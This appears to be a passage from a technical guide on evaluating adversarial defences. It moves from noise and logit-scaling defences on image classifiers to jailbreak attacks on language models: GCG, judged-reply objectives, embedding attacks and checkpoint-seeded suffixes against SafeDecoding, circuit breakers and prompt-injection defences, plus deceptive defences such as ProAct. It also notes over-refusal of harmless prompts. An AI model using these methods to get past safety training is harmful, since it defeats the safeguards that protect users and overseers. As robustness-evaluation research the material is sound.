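Suppose a change to the image lowers the loss by Δ = 0.03, and each returned loss contains independent noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. The difference between two returned losses then has a standard deviation of 0.14, almost five times the improvement. A random search that compares one returned loss with another therefore makes the wrong choice 42% of the time.

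The attacker can query each image k times and use the average:

L̄(x) = (1/k) Σ Lᵢ(x)

The typical error of this average is σ/√k, so four times as many queries halve it. The comparison goes wrong with probability Φ(−Δ√k / (σ√2)):

| Queries per image (k) | Typical error of the average | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 25% |
| 60 | 0.013 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2% |

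To limit wrong comparisons to 5%, the attacker needs k = 2 × (1.645 σ/Δ)², or about 60 queries per image. An improvement half as large needs 240. With an improvement of 0.3, one query per image gives only 2% wrong comparisons, so an attacker should try larger steps before repeating queries. Qin and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 against NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from random directions, when NES's steps were also 0.01. But steps that are too large make the gradient estimate less accurate, which is why raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

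Researchers call averaging over a defence's randomness expectation over transformation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used it in white-box attacks on classifiers that apply a random transformation t to the image:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The left side is the gradient of the expected score, which the attacker wants. The right side is the expected gradient, which the attacker can estimate by averaging gradients over several random draws.

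With a fixed query budget, averaging leaves fewer rounds for the search. Qin and colleagues tested this trade-off with image noise of 0.02 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.9% with one query per image to 83.8% with five and 87.9% with ten. On ImageNet, the success rate of NES fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%. NES used steps of 0.001, a twentieth of the noise, so ten repeats were far too few to make up for the lost rounds.

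Nguyen and colleagues' results show a larger effect. They attacked a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, again with Square Attack and 10,000 queries:

| Noise | Accuracy, 1 query per image | Accuracy, 10 queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| In the image | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| In the features | 58.4% | 23.1% |

Both defences reduced accuracy on unaltered images by the same amount, so adding noise to the features was the better choice here. However, an evaluation without averaging would have overstated its robustness by 35 points. Nguyen and colleagues also report that RayS, which uses only labels, was more effective than the score-based attacks even on the noisy models.

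Noise can still help when combined with another defence. Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats, up to ten, in the attacker's favour. On another CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack then failed on 11.6% of images with noise alone, 49.9% with adversarial training alone and 73.0% with both, although the combination used more noise than the noise-only defence.

Noise can also stop Square Attack's search early, because the attack compares each candidate with the lowest loss so far. If that loss was unusually low by chance, later candidates look worse even when they are better. An evaluator can prevent this by querying the current image again in each round instead of relying on the stored value.

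### Random Logit Scaling

For each query, the defence draws a number m and multiplies every logit by it:

z′ = m × z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b

Dashtbani and colleagues mainly test the ranges 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. Since m is always positive, the order of the classes stays the same. The service in their tests returns the scaled logits, and the attacker knows the defence but not the value of m. With two classes and a true logit gap of 1, the attacker would see:

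| Scale m | Shown logit gap | Top probability | Shown probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.245 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.462 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.9999 |

Suppose a change to the image halves the true gap from 1 to 0.5, while the scale goes from 0.5 to 10. The shown gap then rises from 0.5 to 5, so the attack rejects a good step.

The main tests used 1,000 images from each dataset, 10,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05. The table gives attack success rates on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The SignHunter attack estimates only the sign of each gradient entry.

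| Defence | CIFAR-10: Square | NES | SignHunter | ImageNet: Square | NES | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Image noise, 0.02 | 79.0% | 88.4% | 60.3% | 75.5% | 83.8% | 52.2% |
| Feature noise | 70.9% | 84.9% | 45.1% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 58.0% |
| Logit noise | 66.2% | 87.4% | 43.1% | 87.8% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 79.4% | 18.8% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 24.5% |
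| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 73.0% | 17.9% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 21.4% |

Random scaling did better than the earlier noise defences in every column of the table, but it was not always the best on other networks. On a WideResNet, NES succeeded 78.3% of the time against image noise and 79.6% against scaling, although image noise lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square Attack against the ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its success rate was about ten points higher than in the table, at 69.3% for the narrow scaling range and 53.0% for the wide one.

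The query counts suggest that many of the failed attacks got stuck early. With the wide range on ImageNet, successful runs of Square Attack took 14 queries on average, so most must have succeeded with the starting stripes or the first few squares. In another CIFAR-10 test, the success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and 46.2% after 10,000. Dashtbani and colleagues take this plateau as a sign of genuine robustness. But the defence removes no adversarial inputs, and the same plateau would appear if the attack had stored an unusually low score by chance. For example, if an image with a gap of 4 is scaled by 0.6, the attack stores 2.4. A better image with a gap of 3 can then replace it only if its scale is below 0.8, which happens in about 3% of queries with the narrow range.

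Averaging out the noise takes many queries because the noise grows with the gap. With the narrow range, the standard deviation of the shown gap is 52% of its mean. To detect a fall in the true gap with a 5% error rate, an attacker needs about 20 queries per image if the gap falls from 4 to 3, but about 2,300 if it falls from 4 to 3.9. Widening the range to 1,000 raises the standard deviation only to 58% of the mean, so it adds little protection against an attacker who averages logits. It protects much more against an attacker who averages probabilities, because most answers then put nearly all the probability on one class. Averaging was the only attack that Dashtbani and colleagues tailored to their defence, and it raised the success rate.

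### Cancelling the random scale

An attacker who receives at least three scores can avoid the noise altogether. As with a changed temperature, taking logarithms recovers the gap between any two logits up to a common factor, which here is m:

log p′ᵢ − log p′ⱼ = m (zᵢ − zⱼ)

Both differences in a single answer contain the same m, which cancels when the attacker divides one by the other:

(log p′₁ − log p′₂) / (log p′₁ − log p′₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

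For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, the calculation gives:

| Scale m | Cat minus dog | Cat minus fox | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.667 |

If a change to the image brings the logits to 3.1, 2.9 and 1, the ratio falls to 0.095, whatever scale the service draws. The attacker needs only one query per image to calculate this ratio, and Square Attack could minimise it instead of the margin. AutoAttack's ratio loss already has this form. If the service returns scaled logits, as in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, the attacker doesn't need to take logarithms.

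This derivation is untested, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes an experiment with a loss that ignores the scale. The cancellation is exact, but a search guided by the ratio could be slower than one guided by the true margin. Shrinking all the gaps in equal proportion brings the image closer to the boundary without changing the ratio, and the ratio can also fall because the third class drops further behind.

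Rounding can prevent the cancellation, as it can with a fixed temperature. At a scale of 10, a service that returns four decimals shows both dog and fox as 0.0000. The attacker would have to repeat the query until the scale is below about 2.2, where fox's score is at least 0.001. With the narrow range, this happens about once in six queries.

With the wide range, even unrounded probabilities can be returned as zero. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a class gets exactly zero if its scaled logit is more than about 103 below the highest. Fox's logit is 3 below the highest before scaling, so its probability is zero whenever the scale exceeds about 34, and only one answer in roughly 30 is usable. Relying on those answers still needs fewer queries than averaging when the improvement is small, and the attacker can recognise them because none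 of the three probabilities is zero.

An evaluator can check the derivation by sending one image 20 times and computing the ratio for each answer. If the ratio stays constant while the scores change, the evaluator can then run Square Attack using the ratio.

### AutoAttack on randomised models

White-box attackers face the same problem when a model's randomness makes its gradients vary. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied a defence that applies random changes such as blurring, rotation and noise to several copies of an image, then averages the copies' probabilities. They generated each adversarial image once and classified it ten times with new random draws. The table gives the average accuracy, with changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet:

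| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack, standard mode with 10 draws per step | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD on the averaged loss | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

AutoAttack also has a random mode, which runs two versions of Auto-PGD and averages over 20 draws. On Imagenette it was even weaker than the standard mode, leaving 88.62% accuracy.

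One reason is that AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. This saves time against a deterministic model, because the image will fool the model again. Against a randomised model, a single error may be luck, so the attacker should continue until the image fools the model on most draws. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken after a single error at any point, the model's accuracy was still 77.34% in standard mode and 83.83% in random mode.

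Another reason is variance in the gradient. The PGD baseline also averages over random draws, but it computes a cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues average the logits first and then compute the margin loss, which gave gradients with lower variance. They also put more weight on the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which let information bypass some layers. They combine several momentum terms, which reuse gradients from earlier steps, and so earlier random draws, without extra computation. On Imagenette, accuracy fell only to 51% without momentum, and to 23% with the momentum method but without the new loss. Even the full attack took more than a thousand steps to level off.

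The defence gave some real protection on CIFAR-10, keeping 30% accuracy under attack where an ordinary network kept none. But two deterministic networks with adversarial training kept 45% and 47%. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that noise defences can pass the usual checks for gradient masking even when masking is the source of their apparent robustness.

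### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging removes variance, the random spread of the answers around their mean, but not bias, the difference between that mean and the value the attacker wants. If the noise in a score of 0.30 averages to zero, the attacker can recover 0.30 with enough repeats. But if the service always returns 0.35 for that image, averaging a thousand repeats still gives 0.35.

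Noise can create bias when it passes through a curved function. For example, adding zero-mean noise with standard deviation 0.5 to x = 1 raises the average of x² from 1 to 1.25. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) uses this effect to argue that averaging can't easily defeat noise in the image. However, an attacker doesn't need the noiseless model's scores if success depends on the noisy service's expected scores, because the average converges to those.

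Qin and colleagues make a related argument that averaging has limited effect. They prove an upper bound on the attacker's remaining error, and part of that bound remains however many answers the attacker averages. As with Gradient Confusion Defense, an upper bound can't establish that averaging has limited effect, and in their own tests ten repeats cut Square Attack's failures on CIFAR-10 by more than half.

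Some bias comes from the attacker's own calculation. Khan and colleagues show that if a probability p has noise with standard deviation σ, the average of its logarithm is too low by about σ²/(2p²). For a probability of 0.2 and noise of 0.05, this is 0.03, as large as the improvement in the earlier example. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm divides this bias by the number of queries. Sitawarin and colleagues found a more serious mistake in the original evaluation of BaRT, an earlier defence that uses random transformations. That evaluation replaced the transformations' gradients with those of small networks trained to imitate them. On a version of BaRT whose transformations all have exact gradients, accuracy was 65.28% under an attack using imitated gradients and 26.06% under one using exact gradients. Both attacks averaged over the randomness, so averaging did not correct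 the errors in the imitated gradients.

Javeri and colleagues argue that defences should use deterministic bias because an attacker can average noise away. But averaging takes extra queries for every comparison, whereas a fixed rule may require no extra queries once the attacker has worked it out.

An evaluator can measure the noise and bias in a service's scores by sending the same image 100 times and comparing the scores with those of an undefended copy. The spread shows how many repeats an attack needs, and the difference between the two means shows how much bias will remain after averaging. If all 100 scores are identical, the service may still be adding noise that it derives from the image. The evaluator can then change one pixel by 1/255 between queries and average the scores of these nearly identical images.

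## Attacking language models whose token probabilities have been moved

An attack on a classifier has succeeded once the margin loss turns negative. Most automated white-box attacks on language models have no such built-in test, because they raise the probability that the reply starts with a fixed opening, and a reply can start that way without containing anything harmful. A defence that changes token probabilities can therefore stop these attacks while other prompts still produce harmful replies.

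### The target-string objective

The standard attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a short suffix to a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin by agreeing and repeating the request. If x is the whole prompt and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of that opening, the loss is

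L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model produces the whole opening. If each of the ten tokens in the opening has a probability of 95%, the opening has a probability of 60% and the loss is 0.51. If each has a probability of 10%, the loss is 23 and the opening would appear about once in ten billion samples.

Zou, Wang and colleagues targeted an opening in which the model agrees to the request, rather than a complete harmful reply, because a request has many possible answers and they wanted one suffix to work for many requests. They expected that a model would continue once it had started to agree. Targeting only the first token was risky because a suffix could make agreement likely by replacing the harmful request with a harmless one.

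Text can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, so the search replaces whole tokens. In each round, the attack uses the gradient to find promising replacements at every position of the suffix. It then draws a random sample of them, often 512, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best. A typical run starts from 20 identical punctuation marks and lasts 500 rounds. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

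In 2023, the GCG attack elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, but some newer models resist it without any added defence. In tests for *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B withstood all the GCG prompts and Llama 3.2 3B withstood 98%. A low GCG success rate on such a model is therefore no evidence that an added defence works.

Dang and colleagues propose a defence that scales down or reverses one layer's updates when the model's attention spreads more widely than it did over the prompt. On the older Llama 3.1 8B, the defence raised the failure rate of GCG prompts from 60% to 100%. They leave adaptive attacks to future work, so the 100% figure doesn't cover an attacker who knows the defence.

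### How defences move the probabilities

SafeDecoding changes only the start of the reply. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that when a jailbreak makes agreement the most likely start, tokens that begin a refusal are still near the top of the list. Their defence raises these tokens with the help of an "expert", a copy of the model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens, the decoder takes three steps:

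1. It goes down both models' ranked lists until they have at least five tokens in common, and discards all other tokens.
2. It gives each remaining token x the weight P(x) = p(x) + α (p′(x) − p(x)), where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's.
3. It rescales the weights to sum to one and chooses a token.

With the default α = 3, the weight is 3p′ − 2p. Suppose a jailbreak prompt leads to these invented probabilities:

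| Token | Original | Expert | Weight | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 |
| I | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| As | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Here | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |

The example treats negative weights as zero, which makes the original model's most likely token impossible, so a target that starts with "Sure" has an infinite loss. A token keeps a positive weight only if p′ is greater than (1 − 1/α) p, which is two thirds of p when α = 3. A suffix therefore has to work on both the expert and the original model for the first two tokens, and only on the original model after that.

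SafeDecoding lowered GCG's success rate from 100% to 4% on Vicuna and from 32% to 0% on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues generated the GCG prompts separately for each model but did not describe an attack designed for the combined decoder. Such an attack would use the reshaped probabilities for the first two target tokens and the original model's probabilities for the rest.

Their success rates also depend on a list of refusal phrases, because any reply that contains one counts as safe. They report that 31 of 250 replies (12%) first refused and then complied, and a phrase list would count all of these as safe. However, they also had GPT-4 score the harm in each reply from 1 to 5.

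Adversarial training lowers the target's probability by changing the model's weights. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, introduced such a method under the name R2D2. The training keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. Before each of 500 model updates, it improves eight of them with five rounds of GCG, then updates the model to reduce two losses:

away = −log(1 − p(target | x))

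toward = −log p(refusal | x)

The first loss pushes the probability of GCG's target towards zero, and the second raises the probability of a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. The training restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the prompts varied. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B.

The away loss penalises exactly the quantity that GCG is designed to raise, so GCG is a poor test of whether harmful replies have become unlikely. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later reported that an R2D2 model complied 46.9% of the time when the attacker wrote the start of its reply, compared with 7.8% under GCG.

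Safety training can also extend beyond the first few tokens. Developers train the model to stop partway through a harmful reply, using examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. If such a model has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal at each token, only 13% of the replies that started harmfully are still harmful after 100 tokens. The GCG loss doesn't include these later tokens, so it can be close to zero for a prompt that usually fails.

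Circuit breakers, the method of Zou, Phan and colleagues, work on the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Let h be the original model's activations for a piece of text and h′ those of the model in training. The training minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text and ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction and keeps the activations for other text where they were. Much of the harmful training text is replies without the requests that led to them, so the effect should not depend on the prompt. When a protected model starts a harmful reply, it tends to break off into a refusal or incoherent text. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. When the attacker wrote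 the opening of the model's reply, the attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

### Why the attack fails

A failed GCG run against any of these defences can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Loss on the target | Output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is too unlikely | Levels off at a high value | A refusal from the first words | A target that the defended model finds more likely |
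| No harmful content follows the target | Falls close to zero | The target, then a refusal, harmless text or nonsense | An objective that scores the content of the reply |
| The search is stuck | Levels off at a high value, but falls from a better start | A refusal from the first words | A better start, or a search without discrete tokens |

The success rate alone doesn't distinguish three cases: the model produces the target but no harmful content, training has made the target nearly impossible, or training has only made the search harder. An evaluator can identify the first by checking the loss and reading a few complete replies. The other two look the same in an ordinary run. For example, *HarmBench* shows that GCG could not lower the loss on the R2D2 model, although it could on a comparable model without R2D2. The loss curve alone doesn't show which of the two happened. If the loss on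 the same target falls when GCG starts from a different suffix, the earlier failure was due to the search.

### Targets that the defended model would produce

GCG usually optimises the prompt to elicit the same opening words from every model. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) notes that safety-trained models generally assign low probability to such openings, and often repeat the opening and then refuse. It instead samples replies to the current prompt from the attacked model in every round. A scorer rates these replies for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal, and the best one becomes the next target.

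AdvPrefix instead chooses a fixed opening for each model, looking for openings that are fairly likely under the model and that often lead to a harmful reply when the attacker writes them into the start of the response. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) tried these openings on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. Attacks using the ordinary objective then succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 2% for the usual opening in their main test.

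The samples must come from the system with the defence switched on. In the SafeDecoding example, the first token of an opening that begins with "I" has a loss of only 0.5, while an opening that begins with "Sure" can never appear. Many openings with "I" are refusals, but the 31 replies that refused and then complied show that a harmful reply doesn't have to begin with agreement.

Sampling may rarely produce a harmful reply to use as a target. If a defended model refuses in 999 of 1,000 replies, an evaluator who samples 20 replies per round will see a harmful one in about 2% of rounds. Until the defended model produces one, the evaluator can use harmful replies from the undefended model as the first targets.

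### Scoring the content of sampled replies

Geisler and colleagues show why a likely target is not enough. In one GCG run on Gemma 1.1 7B, the target opening reached a probability above 60%, and the model then completed the reply harmlessly. They replace the fixed target with the average harmfulness of the model's replies:

maximise E[R(y)], where y is a reply the model gives to the prompt

R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge is well calibrated, this average equals the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply, so raising it makes the attack stronger by definition. The ordinary objective is the special case in which the attack considers only the target reply and gives it a score of 1.

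The attack can't compute the average over all possible replies, so it estimates the gradient from a few of them. It uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning:

gradient ≈ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − average score of the other replies) × ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

With four invented scores, the weights are:

| Reply | Score | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.03 | +0.87 |
| Mostly harmless | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
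| Refusal | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The attack makes the first reply more likely and the other three less likely. If all four were refusals, every weight would be zero and the attack would have no signal. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the comparison, so that the attack makes all four replies less likely in that case.

One of the replies they use is a seed, usually the old target opening. The others are a random sample, the greedy reply and, once a harmful reply has appeared, the most likely one found so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding only the random sample barely changed the success rate, from 35% to 36%. The harmful reply raised it to 56% and the greedy reply to 73%.

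The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench. It applied the new objective to GCG and to a version of PGD for text, which searches over mixtures of tokens and then rounds them to real ones:

| Model | GCG, target string | GCG, judged replies | PGD, target string | PGD, judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
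| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

On Llama 3 8B, the new objective also did better than ordinary GCG at most running times, even when GCG ran for 5,000 rounds, ten times the usual number, so more computing time doesn't explain the gain.

More seriously, the attack may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the GCG tests, the same judge guided the search and determined whether the attack had succeeded. In the PGD tests, a smaller judge guided the search and a larger one determined success, and the success rate still rose on all five models. This makes the gain more credible, though both judges come from HarmBench and may share errors. An evaluator should have a person, or a judge not used in the search, check a sample of the successes.

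The loss on the old target was a poor measure of progress. In one run on Llama 3, it fell, then rose after the greedy reply had become harmful, because the model was complying in a different way. Some successful replies began with a refusal.

The objective can also help when gradients are unreliable. When Geisler and colleagues changed tokens at random and used the new objective only to choose the best candidate, the attack still did much better than ordinary GCG. This version requires the defended model's probabilities for sampled replies but not its gradients.

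The success rate against circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B rose from 2% to 23% on all 200 requests. The paper's abstract gives a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the harmful replies from those successes were used as seeds. By either measure, the original GCG test greatly overstated the protection, but 23% is the figure to compare with 2% because both cover all 200 requests. The protected model's replies also tended to stutter towards the end, so an evaluator should check how much usable content they contain.

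### Removing the discrete search

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An embedding attack changes these numbers directly, and the result doesn't have to match a real token's embedding, so the attack can follow the gradient in small steps as PGD does on an image. Real suffixes are a small subset of the inputs it can use, so a perfect embedding attack would be at least as strong as the best text suffix of the same length. This makes it useful as an upper bound on the strength of text attacks.

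Zou, Phan and colleagues had included such an attack in their evaluation and reported low success rates on two models with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, because attacks with no limit on a continuous input normally succeed every time. They made three changes, without tuning any of them:

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
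|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also judging 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The original optimiser was very sensitive to its step size, so the revised attack uses one that takes only the sign of each gradient entry. The original attack also started from a row of repeated letters. The models produced the target opening and then kept repeating the same letter, so the attack reached its target without eliciting harmful content. Starting from meaningful sentences solved this.

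For the last change, Schwinn and Geisler generated a reply after every five steps of the attack and counted a success if any of the 20 replies was harmful. This is reasonable, because an attacker needs only one harmful reply, but it also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 18% of requests would show a false success. They checked 20 replies by hand and found one false positive, on a request where other replies were harmful. Three of 20 replies that the judge had labelled harmless were in fact harmful.

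The same attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. A 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless, or that a text prompt with the same effect exists. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat for a model that outsiders can reach only through text, and recommend them mainly as a sanity check. But anyone can run the attack on a model with public weights.

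The check is most useful when GCG's loss stays high. If an embedding attack quickly makes the same target likely, the discrete search is probably an obstacle, although there may still be no sequence of real tokens that makes the target likely. If the embedding attack also fails, the evaluator should first suspect the optimiser, the loss or a vanished gradient in the defended decoder.

### Starting from earlier versions of the model

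A better starting suffix can help when the discrete search gets stuck. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski et al., 2025) describes Checkpoint-GCG, an attack that finds such suffixes using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers usually save while training the defence. The attack first breaks an early checkpoint, which is still weak. It then starts from the resulting suffix on the next checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a suffix that works on one is usually close to a suffix that works on the other.

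The tests covered defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model processes. StruQ trains the model to ignore instructions in the part of the input reserved for data. SecAlign pursues the same aim by training the model to prefer replies that answer the user. The main test counted an attack as successful if the reply began with a particular harmless word. Because that word was also GCG's target, the test measured only how well GCG's search reached its target.

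Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on up to 100% of inputs against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign, with 50 inputs per model. Ordinary GCG reached 6% on Llama 3 8B with SecAlign, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used barely helped. In a more varied test with 20 hidden instructions, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% and ordinary GCG on 15% with the same number of steps, so Checkpoint-GCG's advantage came from its starting point rather than from more computation.

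An outside evaluator rarely has the checkpoints but may have the weights of the model before and after the defence, θ₀ and θ₁. Intermediate models are then easy to construct:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ₀ + λ θ₁, with λ rising from 0 to 1

With 51 such models, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 inputs against SecAlign, taking about 1,200 steps on average. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 70% to 97%.

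The suffixes can also work on models that the attacker did not use to find them. Yang and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on many inputs to Llama 3 8B with SecAlign, then tried it on Meta's released model with a newer version of the defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time without any further search, while a suffix from ordinary GCG never succeeded. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models did not work on Meta's model.

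These results concern prompt injection, and they might differ for refusal training. The idea should also extend to defences that act during decoding. With SafeDecoding, the evaluator could begin with α = 0, which gives the original model's probabilities over the shared tokens, and raise α to 3 in small steps, starting each attack from the suffix found at the previous step. This version needs no checkpoints, but it is untested.

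### Replies that imitate success

Some defences interfere with the attacker's judge rather than change the model's harmful replies. Like the classifiers that return misleading scores, they rely on the attacker believing what the service returns. Many automated jailbreaks rewrite the prompt after each refusal and stop when their own judge reports a success. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called ProAct. When the model refuses a request, ProAct has another model write a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, for example meaningless text in a code such as Base64. The writing and testing repeat until a test judge classifies the reply as harmful or the number of attempts runs out.

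If S_a is the attacker's judge and S_t a judge that is always right, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, ProAct tries to maximise

E[S_a(reply) × (1 − S_t(reply))]

This is the share of replies that fool the attacker and contain no harm. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests for two attacks. PAIR rewrites a single prompt, while X-Teaming spreads the request over a conversation:

| Model | PAIR | PAIR with ProAct | X-Teaming | X-Teaming with ProAct |
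|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 3% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 4% | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 1% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 0% | 54% | 29% |

ProAct replaces only refusals, so a single prompt that makes the undefended model comply also works on the defended model, unless the refusal detector mistakes the answer for a refusal. Like a label-preserving defence for a classifier, ProAct makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't remove them. An evaluator can search for successful prompts with ProAct switched off, then submit them with it switched on.

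The evaluator should also prevent a false success from ending the attack early. Suppose each new prompt has a 3% chance of a real success and the query budget is 60. An attack that uses the whole budget breaks 84% of requests, while one that stops after two queries breaks 6%. For a fair score, the evaluator should run the attack to the end of its budget, keep every reply and give them all to an independent judge that can decode disguised text. A request counts as broken if any of its replies is harmful, whatever the attacker's judge decided.

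Evaluations should report separately how often replies fool the attacker's judge. This rate matters because an attacker who can't trust the judge has to check more replies. But it depends on the judge, which an attacker can replace without changing anything else.

ProAct can also mislead ordinary users. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does not reduce usefulness because it acts only when the model has already refused, but models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Dang and colleagues measured an average refusal rate of 5.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on harmless prompts about sensitive topics. With ProAct, users whose harmless requests are refused could receive disguised nonsense instead of a plain refusal.

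Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, offer a mathematical argument for misleading replies. In their model, an attacker hides an aim by combining skills such as role-play and metaphor, and a defender can block only c pairs of an aim and a combination. With N combinations, the share of attacks that get through is

1 − (c/N) × (probability of the most common aim)

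If the defender can make the attacker believe that one combination works best for each aim, the defender needs to block only that combination. The share then falls to 1 minus the total probability of the c most common aims. With 120 combinations, 20 equally common aims and c = 10, it falls from 99.6% to 50%. The theorem assumes that the attacker believes the false results, so it can't show that the deception would work against an attacker with a better judge.

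*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to mislead an attack's search. The developer chooses 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tunes the model so that a suffix containing them gets a lower loss than a similar suffix without them, and so that the gradient favours them. The training is also meant to keep the loss too high for a harmful reply. The model learns to answer trap suffixes with harmless text that contains no refusal, so an attack that stops when refusal phrases disappear ends too soon. If a jailbreak works anyway, the trap tokens in the prompt may reveal it.

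Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it evades this detection. Counted this way, the average success rate over five attacks and three models fell from 53% to 1%. If flagged replies also count as successes, the rate after the fall is 8.27%, because detection flagged about 88% of the harmful replies. The difference is largest for an attack named Transfer, which produced harmful replies to 30% of requests, and detection flagged all of those replies.

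Flagging a prompt prevents harm only if the service then withholds the reply. An evaluator should therefore report a harmful-reply rate of 8.27% for a service that still answers flagged prompts, and 1% for one that blocks them all. Blocking also rejects some ordinary inputs, at most 0.38% on two of the models but 3% to 6% on Vicuna. Du and colleagues report that Snare remains effective under adaptive attacks. One adaptive test should exclude the trap tokens from the search, because an attacker who has the weights may be able to identify them from how strongly the gradient points towards them.

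## Checking whether a failed attack is a broken attack

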